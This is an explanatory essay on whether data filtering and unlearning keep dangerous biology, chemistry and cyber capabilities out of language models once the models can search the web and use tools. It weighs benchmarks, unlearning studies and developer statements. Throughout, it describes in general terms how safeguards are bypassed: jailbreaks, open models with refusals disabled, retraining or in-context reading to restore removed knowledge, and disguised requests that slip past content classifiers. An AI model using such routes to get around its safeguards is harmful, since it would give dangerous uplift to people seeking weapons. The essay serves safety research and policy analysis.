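# Does removing a dangerous capability from an AI model still work once the model can use tools and search the web?

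## Capability thresholds, ways of removing a capability, and what tools add

Large language models are programs that generate text, and most of their abilities come from training on an enormous quantity of documents, much of it gathered from the web. These documents include microbiology papers, chemistry textbooks and computer-security manuals, so training can give a model abilities its developer doesn't want it to have. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and some have tried to remove them, either by leaving certain documents out of the training data or by altering the finished model so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. Both methods count as capability removal. The usual check afterwards is to question the bare model, which answers from its training and the prompt alone. However, many people now use models with tools that can search the web, open documents and run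 software over many steps, and information about the removed subject is still on the web.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so developers try to match them to the danger. For example, a person with basic scientific training, perhaps a year or two of undergraduate biology, would almost certainly fail to make a biological weapon alone. Once a model can give this person substantial help, it has crossed the threshold, and its developer is supposed to respond with tighter access controls, closer monitoring or better protection of the model against theft. A developer whose next model looks likely to cross the threshold can build those safeguards, or can try to keep the model below it by making the model worse at the subject.

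*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the threshold as a gate and the actor's resources as a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. A state programme already has most of the staff, laboratories and materials it needs. A novice has very little, and a model can supply some of what is missing, such as explanations, plans and troubleshooting, but no materials. Whether a model is above a threshold therefore depends on the actor, the outcome and the baseline for comparison. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, now including at least the internet. Developers' policies specify the actor, outcome and baseline in different words, and the differences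 matter.

### Refusal and inability

A model that gives no dangerous help may be refusing, or it may be unable to help. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further, after the main training, on examples of declining requests that look harmful. The model still has the dangerous knowledge. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that such a model judges a request entirely by what the user types, so a user can change the answer by inventing a laboratory and a good purpose. Prompts that get around refusal training are called jailbreaks, and people keep finding them.

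Inability would be a stronger safeguard than refusal because, as *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues, a jailbreak gains nothing if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. But legitimate users lose access to that knowledge too. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask. A developer could let a refusing model answer verified researchers, but a model that lacks the knowledge couldn't help them.

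The two conditions can look identical from the outside, since both produce a useless answer. A developer who claims that a model is below a threshold because it *cannot* help therefore needs some reason, beyond a run of bad answers, to think that nobody could bring the ability back.

### WMDP, the standard test

Because a public test on how to build a weapon would be dangerous, Li and colleagues built a proxy benchmark, which tests related knowledge that is harmless in itself. The published version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and about closely related topics, but left out the hazardous knowledge itself. To check the proxy,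 Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the models' knowledge of the subject. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together into a working sequence of steps. This is reasonable for a model without tools. It does not carry over to a model with tools, because the team drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which a search engine can find.

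The multiple-choice format also lets a model get some questions right without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. The paper's stricter version drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. Even this version tests only factual knowledge, not whether a model can plan an experiment, interpret a photograph of a failed one or work through a long task. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

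### Filtering the training data

Data filtering happens before the model is trained. By mid-2025 some developers had said they did it, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they filtered, how they did it, or how well it worked. The O'Brien team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, explains all three in its own study.

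The team started from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics and had a language model extract a list of characteristic terms. A simple program then searched the whole training collection for those terms. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, that estimated how likely each document was to belong to the unwanted subject. The team removed documents that scored above a cut-off. In a stricter variant, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training collection. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

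Filtering took less than one per cent as much computing as training. But a developer whose finished model contains too much knowledge of virology has to train a new one from scratch to get the benefit, which takes far more computing than the filtering. Filters also let some unwanted text through and discard some harmless biology.

### Unlearning, and why it proved shallow

Unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by modifying the finished model. It usually requires a forget set, which contains texts on the subject to remove, and a retain set, which contains texts on everything the model should keep. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, shows how the two sets work together.

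As a model reads, each of its layers turns every word or fragment of a word into a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU picks one layer and a random direction *u*, and adjusts the model to make a single quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is the average squared distance between the layer's activations on the forget texts and the vector *c·u*, where *c* is a scaling number. Minimising it pushes those activations towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot use. L_retain is the average squared distance between the layer's activations on the retain texts and those of an untouched copy of the model. Minimising it keeps the model's handling of ordinary text unchanged. The number α sets the balance between the two. On Zephyr-7B, an openly available model, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to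 31.2 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1.

These figures are impressive, but the procedure achieves them by changing the weights of three layers so that the model turns text on the subject into noise. It doesn't find and delete the facts. Someone who knew no biology but always picked the longest answer would score about fifteen points higher than the treated Zephyr, which suggests that the low score comes less from ignorance than from interference with how the model handles the questions. Li and colleagues tested for leftover knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answer from the model's activations, and these did little better than chance. But the researchers also reported that further training on cybersecurity texts restored the lost cybersecurity score.

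*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means for unlearning to remove information. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the treated model should look the same whichever year is true. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, which means the treated weights U(θ) carry no information about the answer Y. Deeb and Roger argue that classifiers of the kind Li and colleagues used cannot establish this, because they read activations and are too weak to detect what lies in the weights.

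In their own test, they split a set of unlearned facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group would not help a model guess the other. They retrained the treated model on one group and tested it on the other. Apart from lucky guesses, anything it got right must still have been in the weights. For knowledge from the original training, every method they tried left at least 88 per cent of the earlier accuracy recoverable, provided that the unlearning had not also badly damaged the model's other abilities. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because the scores before and after both include lucky guesses. If a model had scored 65 per cent on a four-option test before unlearning, recovering 88 per cent of that score would mean regaining about 80 per cent of its margin over guessing. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached the same verdict by other methods in *An Adversarial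 Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, concluding that unlearning mostly obscures hazardous knowledge, much as refusal training does.

Researchers now use the term tamper resistance for how well a removed capability stays removed when someone trains the model further. Surveying the field in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several hundred steps of such training, or fewer, consistently undid existing protections, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, still lists rapid recovery of removed capabilities as a central problem, but it relies partly on the 2024 experiments and so adds less new evidence than its date suggests. It also describes a newer approach that simulates the most damaging small change an attacker could make to the weights and trains the model to withstand it. In *Exclusive Unlearning*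 (2026), the developer specifies what the model should keep and the method tries to make it forget everything else, so nobody has to compile a complete list of harmful material. Neither approach directly addresses what happens when a model gets the missing material from an outside source.

### What search adds

Filtering and unlearning both affect the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A model also uses its context window, the text available to it at a given moment: the user's request, any supplied documents, and whatever the model has written so far.

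Suppose a user asks a model with a search tool about something its training did not cover. The model writes a query, and a program around the model sends it to a search engine and pastes the results into the context window. The model processes the results and requests one of the pages, whose text is also added to the window. It may then answer from that text, search for an unfamiliar term on the page, or pass a formula from the page to a piece of software and get a number back in the window. This can go on for dozens of rounds without changing the model's weights.

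Knowledge in a model's weights is always available, but it is imprecise and stops at the training cutoff. Knowledge in the context is exact and can be current, but the model has it only if somebody wrote it down, the search found it and nobody blocked the page, and it is gone when the session ends. The model also needs enough background to write a sensible query, recognise the right page and follow the argument. Much of that background is general scientific literacy, which developers try to preserve when they remove a narrow subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use a passage supplied in the context. An unlearning method like RMU might in principle interfere with reading as well, since it disrupts how the model processes a subject wherever the text comes from.

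For these reasons, a test of the model on its own is less conclusive than it seems. CSIS notes that measured performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, the software around the model and the user's skill, so the same model can get quite different results when measured against the same threshold.

### Who is still watching

Many commercial models run only on computers that the developer controls. The developer can screen the text users send and receive, keep records, close accounts, withdraw the model and decide which tools to connect. Outsiders cannot access the weights directly, though some companies sell a service that trains the model further on a customer's data. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind for unlearning, which the company would apply as the last step before putting the model into service. The 2024 findings are less damaging in this setting, since an attacker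 who cannot retrain the model cannot restore the knowledge that way.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, retrain them and run the result in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so this problem is important. Any protection must be in the weights themselves, which is why tamper resistance matters so much for open-weight models.

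Search can make up for missing knowledge in both hosted and open-weight models, because a model can read a web page without anyone altering its weights. With a hosted model, the text passes through the company's computers before it enters the context window, even if the user's own program fetched it, so the company can inspect, log or block it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer chooses the search tool and the documents, and the developer sees neither.

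## The view that removal fails once a model can look things up

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on data filtering to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is appealing, because an attacker would gain nothing by jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights if the model didn't know much about the dangerous subject. Some of his reasons against it are based on what Anthropic saw when it tried filtering, and others are forecasts.

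| Wei's claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Filtering out only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on ability in these fields | Reported finding, no figures |
| Broader filtering had mixed results | Reported finding, no figures |
| Anthropic also tried filtering "this kind of data", in connection with models doing their own research, and it did not give enough assurance | Reported finding, but unclear |
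| The problem will grow as models use tools to do research and depend less on what they learned in training | Prediction |
| Doing better would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful for science | Prediction about work Anthropic did not do |
| The reduction in risk may not be worth the loss to the life sciences | Judgement, which Wei left open |
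| Classifiers that screen conversations defend well and are easier to update against new attacks | Claim about another safeguard, with some published figures |

Wei limited these claims to chemical and biological misuse. He said the balance could be quite different for other dangers, and he wouldn't rule out filtering subjects with few legitimate uses.

The most important claim here, that tools will undo the benefit of filtering, is a prediction. The third row of the table is the closest to a finding about tools, but it is hard to interpret because "this kind of data" could mean documents that teach a model how to do research or pages that a search tool returns. Those would be very different experiments. Wei did not describe the filters or give model sizes. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied with a list of things outsiders would need to know, including whether the filter was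 a simple word list or had several stages, whether the tests used textbook questions or long practical tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic replaced the discarded documents with harmless biology. In the researcher's own project, that replacement had repaired most of the damage to ordinary knowledge.

Until Anthropic answers, Wei's statement is best treated as testimony from someone in a good position to know. Anthropic can afford to train much larger models than most outside researchers can. But it also wants scientists to use its models, which gives it a reason to dislike a safeguard that removes biology knowledge.

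Few results on narrow filtering have been published, and they fit his account loosely. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging experiment from Anthropic itself, in which filtering cut the model's margin over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. More recently, in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it plans to publish. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and simulated practice environments, but had kept general coding. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, about a tenth below the 90.5 per cent scored by a similar version without these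 measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which probably makes it an unusually hard case for a narrow filter.

### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Wei didn't spell out why tools should matter so much. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already made the argument in general form. The paper comes from Google DeepMind; it is short and contains no experiments. Its starting point is in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to do a task that was absent from its training after reading a description of the task in the prompt. Suppose that a developer takes a model M and makes it unlearn some forbidden material X, which produces an altered model M′. Shumailov and colleagues argue that an attacker can then find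 a prompt for which

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

After removal, a model given the right text in its prompt behaves on the forbidden subject about as the original model did without that text. This is called ununlearning, defined informally as using in-context learning to give a model knowledge it has lost or never had.

The words "never had" make the argument much stronger because they extend it beyond shallow methods like RMU to perfect removal. Researchers call unlearning exact when the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forbidden data, and no method can remove data more thoroughly than that. If a prompt can teach the subject to a model that never saw it, a prompt can also get around every form of unlearning, as well as a data filter that let nothing through.

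Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that knows six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs them for other animals, so a user can reintroduce the tiger by describing it in a sentence. Removing stripes as well would prevent this but make the model worse at recognizing zebras. They see the same conflict in chemistry, where a developer may want a model to help with school essays but not with explosives, although both draw on the same basic knowledge.

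It is uncertain how far the example applies to weapons. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but a laboratory procedure can run to many pages and still leave out things an experienced technician does by habit. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't do every task perfectly from a description alone. The argument as it stood in 2024 also has a gap, because somebody has to put the missing knowledge in the prompt. An attacker who can do that already has the knowledge, so the model may not add much. Search closes much of this gap, because the model can find the text itself and the user needs to know only what they want to achieve.

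O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models could use a passage placed in front of them, argued in a 2025 footnote that a model with a search tool would probably offer limited uplift, since a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien, the paper's lead author, withdrew this argument in autumn 2026. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that he had based his view too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He says that although he can program well himself, he gets an enormous amount of help from a group of AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

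This is one researcher's impression of his own work in machine learning, not biology, so it is weak evidence about weapons. But it does point to something the footnote left out, which is that a person with a search engine still has to choose the queries, read the results, discard the bad ones and combine the rest, and a model with tools can now do much of that work. O'Brien now considers data filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the subject and from reasoning about it in context, and that the science for this doesn't yet exist.

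Shumailov and colleagues instead conclude that developers need content filtering. This means screening the queries people send to a finished model and the responses it returns, not filtering its training data. They don't promise that screening will be enough. Whether a query is harmful often depends on its context, and a user can split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. Even a refusal can reveal useful information, since it may indicate which of several recipes is worth pursuing.

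### Why the second test is harder to pass

Let C(M, T) stand for the best performance that anyone can get from a model M on some dangerous task when the model may use any of the tools in a set T. C(M, ∅) is then the best performance of the bare model. Since a model can always leave its tools unused, having them available cannot lower its best performance:

C(M, T) ≥ C(M, ∅)

A model passes if its best performance is below some threshold τ. If C(M, T) is less than τ, then C(M, ∅) is too, so a model that passes with tools also passes without them. The reverse doesn't follow, because C(M, ∅) can be well under τ while C(M, T) is over it. A developer who has tested only the bare model has therefore run the test that is easier to pass.

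The same reasoning applies when a model gains one more tool. A model that stays below the threshold with today's search engines and scientific software may exceed it with next year's. A company that hosts its model can repeat the test when better tools appear and restrict access if the model exceeds the threshold. A company that releases an open-weight model can't restrict access to copies people have already downloaded.

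A test measures the performance the testers got, which may be lower than C, the best performance anyone can get. A model may therefore score lower with tools than without, for instance because it spends its time on useless pages. Such a result is consistent with the inequality, because it means the testers haven't yet found a good way to use the tools. The higher of the two scores is the better estimate of what the model can do.

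The inequality shows that the second test is at least as hard to pass as the first, but not how much harder it is. The following invented scores illustrate how large the difference could be on a hypothetical test that a model passes by scoring below 50.

| Invented scores | Bare model | Model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60 | 75 |
| Filtered | 35 | 68 |
| Reduction due to filtering | 25 | 7 |

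The filtered model passes the test comfortably without tools but fails it by a wide margin with them, for two reasons. First, tools raise the unfiltered model's score by 15 points, so filtering would have to lower the score by just over 25 points to bring it below 50, compared with just over 10 without tools. Second, the filtered model can look up much of what it is missing, so tools raise its score by 33 points and filtering makes less difference.

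The share of the original reduction that survives can be called the retained reduction. Writing U for the unfiltered model and F for the filtered one, it is

R = [C(U, T) − C(F, T)] / [C(U, ∅) − C(F, ∅)] = (75 − 68) / (60 − 35) = 7/25

or 28 per cent. If the view in this section is right, R should be small for most kinds of dangerous knowledge that somebody has written down, and it should shrink as models get better at research.

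R doesn't show whether a model is below a threshold. Even if the full 25-point reduction had remained, the filtered model with tools would have scored exactly 50 and narrowly failed. A much weaker model could keep almost none of the reduction and still pass, because its score was never near 50. R is also misleading when a test is too easy. If both models get nearly everything right with tools, R will be close to zero, although a harder test might have shown a real difference between them.

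Calculating R requires four scores, and studies of removal don't always report the two that involve tools. For example, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with the company AE Studio on a method that adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Only that group learns from texts on the subject. After training, the developer can delete the group or leave it in place for a laboratory it trusts. In models of up to five billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as never having trained on the texts. The researchers measured this by how well the model predicted the next piece of text, not by how well it performed practical tasks. The result is good evidence about C(F, ∅), but it doesn't establish C(F, T).

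### A high bar and a low bar

People who discuss filtering sometimes describe staying below a threshold with tools as a high bar, and sometimes as a very low one. They usually mean the same requirement. "High" means that it is difficult to meet, and "low" means that it permits little ability. The less ability it permits, the harder it is to meet.

The level is low compared with what the best models can do. Anthropic's threshold, as O'Brien and colleagues quote it, is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training. Already in 2025, the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that it gave the model stronger safeguards as a precaution. Models have improved a lot since then. To keep a current model below this level when it can use a search engine, a developer must make it much worse at a subject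 than it would otherwise be, and the model must not be able to make up the loss by reading.

This also limits what we can conclude from Wei's statement. Anthropic's negative result concerns one demanding goal, getting a strong model under a threshold set for novices. Filtering may still be useful for other purposes. Some abilities that worry developers, such as a model's skill at evading the people who monitor it, may depend more on what the model can do unaided, and for these it would be right to test the model without tools.

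### The perfect filter

In an online discussion of Wei's post, one commenter argued that even a perfect filter would not stop a model with search and software from finding dangerous knowledge, reading it and reasoning about it. Such a filter would leave no information about the dangerous subject in the model's weights, which is the strict standard that Deeb and Roger set for unlearning. The model would score no better than chance on tests of dangerous knowledge and lose nothing on tests of ordinary knowledge. The filter would work at any size of model, and no prompting or retraining would get around it.

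Another participant doubted that such a filter could exist. People originally developed the dangerous technologies from more basic science, so a sufficiently capable model with strong scientific knowledge might do the same without any tools. Anthropic acknowledges a milder version of this concern: some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Neither point undermines the thought experiment, which deliberately assumes the best case for filtering.

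The commenter then asked what would stop the model with tools. The developer could, for example, train the model not to use its tools for dangerous purposes, or monitor it while it works and block anything dangerous. The commenter argued that if a method of this kind worked, the developer would no longer need the filter, and that without such a method the filter would be ineffective.

One weakness in this dilemma is that controlling tool use doesn't replace a filter. Even if a developer trains a model never to search for a dangerous subject, or blocks the relevant pages, an unfiltered model can still answer from its weights. The filter would be redundant only if another safeguard caught dangerous answers wherever the knowledge came from.

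Such a safeguard would also have to be nearly perfect, and the ones that exist are not. Wei's preferred alternative is Constitutional Classifiers, programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Developers train them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, so about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded.

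A classifier can also be switched off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic disclosed such a failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them did not screen them adequately. Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But according to The Next Web, the company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it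 has similar problems it doesn't know about.

Two imperfect safeguards can work better together than either does alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 5 of every 100 harmful attempts, and that a filtered model with search still gives dangerous help in 60 of every 100 attempts where an unfiltered model would have. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, both safeguards fail together in 3 of every 100 attempts. That figure rises to 5 if the filter also fails on every attempt the classifier misses, and drops to zero if the filter works on all of them.

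Much depends on whether filtering and the classifier fail in the same cases, and here the critics of filtering still have a strong point. The classifier may let through a technical page that looks harmless. The filtered model then learns from the page what the filter had kept out, so both safeguards fail. But if a user gets past the classifier by disguising a question, the filtered model still can't answer it if it has no search tool or finds nothing useful with it. Whether filtering would have added any protection on the contractor platforms therefore depends largely on whether the models there could search the web.

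The only part of the dilemma that still holds is the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A company that already stops 95 attacks in 100 may reasonably decide that stopping another one or two isn't worth making its model worse at biology for every honest user, which is close to what Wei argued. This reasoning applies only to a company that hosts its own model. The developer of an open-weight model has no second safeguard, so the only protection left is whatever reduction in capability remains once the model can search.

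## The view that removal still helps, especially when look-ups can be limited

Kyle O'Brien, the *Deep Ignorance* researcher who replied to Wei, argued that Wei's post gave people too little evidence to change their minds in either direction. He didn't deny that a model can use text it finds. In his own project, a fairly simple filter had lowered small models' WMDP scores nearly to the level of guessing while barely affecting their scores on ordinary biology questions. He took this as a sign that a model might keep a college-level understanding of biology and still be much less dangerous.

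O'Brien also asked about the filter's design, the type of test and the replacement documents. He wanted to know how much harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects Anthropic's models had lost for a given drop in dangerous ability, and whether the company had tried to restore it by training the models further on safe material. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones. The answers matter because Wei's main objection is the loss of useful knowledge. If a better filter or a little further training would have kept most of the useful biology, then the loss that discouraged Anthropic was due to its particular method.

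Some evidence suggests that better filters are possible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filtering by token (the words and fragments of words that a model reads) instead of by document. Models can learn an ability from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so a document-level filter has to throw away a lot of good text to catch those passages. The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving biology. The paper supports O'Brien's suspicion that a crude filter makes the trade-off look worse than it has to be, but it doesn't show that a finer one would have satisfied Anthropic.

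### When the refusals come off

The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can disable the refusals, and users can often download a copy in which someone else has already done so. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested four small open models alongside copies that other people had published with the refusal mechanism disabled. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate was 90 per cent for the original Qwen model and 10 per cent for the altered copy. It fell from 88 to 24 per cent for Gemma and from 86 to 46 for Mistral, but only from 82 to 58 for LLaMA.

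Once a model's refusals are gone, the only knowledge it can't give the user is what the developer kept out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues point out that refusals can also disappear by accident, when a company trains an open model further on its own documents. Their filtered models learned nothing dangerous from this kind of harmless training.

A determined attacker could retrain the model on the removed subject, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that the hard part would be getting good training data. Assembling the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and those are only a harmless proxy. The researchers admit that nobody knows how much an attacker would have to spend to get a useful result. Their argument is reasonable for retraining, which takes thousands of documents, but much weaker for search, where the model may need only the one page that answers the question.

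Removal offers similar protection when someone steals a hosted model's weights or gets past its safeguards with a jailbreak, which is the advantage Wei granted at the outset. The two cases differ once the model can search. A thief runs the stolen copy on their own computers with any search tool they like, as the user of an open-weight model would. Someone using a jailbreak is still using a model that runs on the host's computers, with only the tools the host provides. If the host limits what those tools can reach, a successful jailbreak of a filtered model may yield very little.

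O'Brien and colleagues think filtering could also support safety cases for hosted models. Developers increasingly write these structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, and one way to argue this is to show that the model is incapable of the harm. If a model still lacks an ability after people have tried hard to train it back in, that is much better evidence of incapacity than bad answers alone. But if the safety case covers a product with a search tool, this evidence applies to only part of the product.

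### What limited search would have to achieve

A host that limits look-ups is replacing the full set of tools T with a smaller set T′. Since a model can do no more with fewer tools, C(M, T′) ≤ C(M, T). The hope is that the filtered model stays below the threshold τ with the smaller set even though it would exceed it with the full one. For filtering to have made the difference, the unfiltered model must also be at or above the threshold with the same limited tools:

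C(F, T′) < τ ≤ C(U, T′)

The invented scores from the earlier test, with 50 again as the mark a model must stay below, can be extended to show this.

| Invented scores | No tools | Limited search | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60 | 66 | 75 |
| Filtered | 35 | 45 | 68 |

With open search, both models fail. The unfiltered model scores 60 even without tools, so limiting its search can't bring it under 50. The filtered model passes with limited search. In this example, a product that has to include some kind of search needs both filtering and search limits.

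This is why controlling tool use doesn't replace a filter. The protection depends on the score staying near 45, and the score drifts back towards 68 if users can get most of what they want through the limited search.

### Queries, libraries and separate versions

A model that lacks information on a subject has to look it up, which gives the host a query to log and a page to check, whereas a model that can answer from its weights leaves the host only the conversation to judge. The query may also reveal more than the user's request, because a user can disguise a question with an invented story, but a web search usually has to include the ordinary name of the thing. But a cautious user could ask for a broad review article and have the model find the relevant paragraph. They could also paste in a document they found elsewhere, which the host could still screen, but there would be no query to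 check.

Hosts can also control access to sources. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filtered model's ability to learn from what it reads can be an advantage. A company could keep a database of dual-use material, which can be used for good or harm, and connect it only when the model is working for a trusted user. The model could then read sensitive virology when helping a vaccine researcher, but not when helping other users. Access to this knowledge can't be restricted in the same way with an unfiltered model, because the model already learned it in training.

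This works only if general users cannot get the same material through ordinary search. A host could connect these users' model to a fixed library that leaves out the sensitive documents, which is fairly dependable but gives up the live web. Or it could let the model search the web and block particular pages, but it would then have to recognise those pages, including copies and summaries of them.

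Someone also has to decide who counts as trusted. Wybitul proposes that experts help sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own check. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, but users must show identification to get gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. He estimates that an identity check would cost under two dollars a user, and that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The proposal is untested, and he acknowledges that it would tie people's identities to their questions and could shut out researchers in countries without the right certificates.

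In his reply to Wei, O'Brien also proposed making two versions of the model. He reasoned that a small number of scientists may get most of the benefits of dual-use biology, while much of the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could therefore train one model on filtered data and make both versions from it. The general version would go through the usual final stages of training and be offered to more than 99 per cent of users, with knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate. The specialist version would first be trained further on the material the filter had removed, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

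Anthropic writes that offering both filtered and unfiltered versions means training two models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest ones, and gives this as a reason for its research on removable groups of neurons. Wybitul likes the robustness of separate models but expects a company to end up maintaining dozens of them. O'Brien's plan avoids much of the expense of training two models, because both versions share the long first stage of training and only the specialist one needs the extra material. It would still become hard to manage if a company wanted a different version for every sensitive subject.

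The plan also relies on a filtered model learning the missing subject well when somebody supplies the documents. This helps the developer, but if the general version's weights leaked, a thief with a good collection of papers could teach it the subject just as easily. A general version with unrestricted web access could also read much of what the specialist version has learned.

### How well hosts can screen what a model reads

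In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide the most direct evidence on screening. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests, ranging from arguments against the harmful act to direct help with it. They gave the pages to language models and then tried several ways of detecting the danger with Llama Guard, an openly available program that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

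| What Llama Guard was given | What happened |
|---|---|
| The page alone | It flagged 25 per cent of all pages, and 39.4 per cent of those that directly help with the harmful act |
| The page together with an openly harmful request | It caught 86.1 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones |
| The same pages with a neutral request to summarise them | It caught 35.0 per cent |
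| The model's finished answer | Harmful answers fell to 5.1 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 21 to 25 per cent of harmless answers |

The overall figure for pages overstates the filter's failures, because many of the pages contain warnings, which a good filter should let through. More worryingly, the filter also let through three in five of the directly helpful pages. It did much better when it was given a harmful request along with the page, but most of that improvement disappeared when the user asked for a summary instead. The filter apparently reacted more to the request than to the page. This is a problem for any plan to control look-ups, because users who want to hide their purpose will leave it out of their requests.

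Checking the finished answer worked best, reducing the rate of harmful answers to 5.1 per cent. In the main experiment, which did not use this check, models that fetched a page gave harmful answers to 47.1 per cent of requests. The check also raised many false alarms, perhaps partly because the filter read each answer next to a harmful request, which would make even an innocent reply look suspicious.

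Llama Guard is a small general-purpose program, and most of the requests had nothing to do with biology. A company that built a classifier for one narrow subject could probably do better. But legitimate and dangerous questions about the same virus can look very much alike, which makes them hard for a narrow classifier to separate.

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested six combinations of hosted models and separate checking programs on biology questions. The model could refuse a question. If it answered, the checking program could add a warning to the draft, cut parts of it or block it. A combination passed if it was unlikely to interfere with more than 20 per cent of ordinary laboratory questions and if it intervened more often on risky requests than on harmless ones about the same topic. Two combinations passed, and both used the same Claude Opus model. The entire benefit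 came from Opus's own refusals, which were 55.3 percentage points more common for the risky requests. Adding the checking programs left that gap unchanged in one combination and narrowed it slightly in the other.

Mahato then tested the two successful combinations on 104 new pairs of questions. They still treated risky questions more strictly, but he could no longer rule out that they interfered with 40 to 50 per cent of the harmless ones, far above his limit of 20 per cent. He also tested automated judges meant to identify any dangerous content left in an edited answer, and none was reliable enough to use. A host that cuts passages from an answer therefore can't yet use one to confirm that it cut the right passages.

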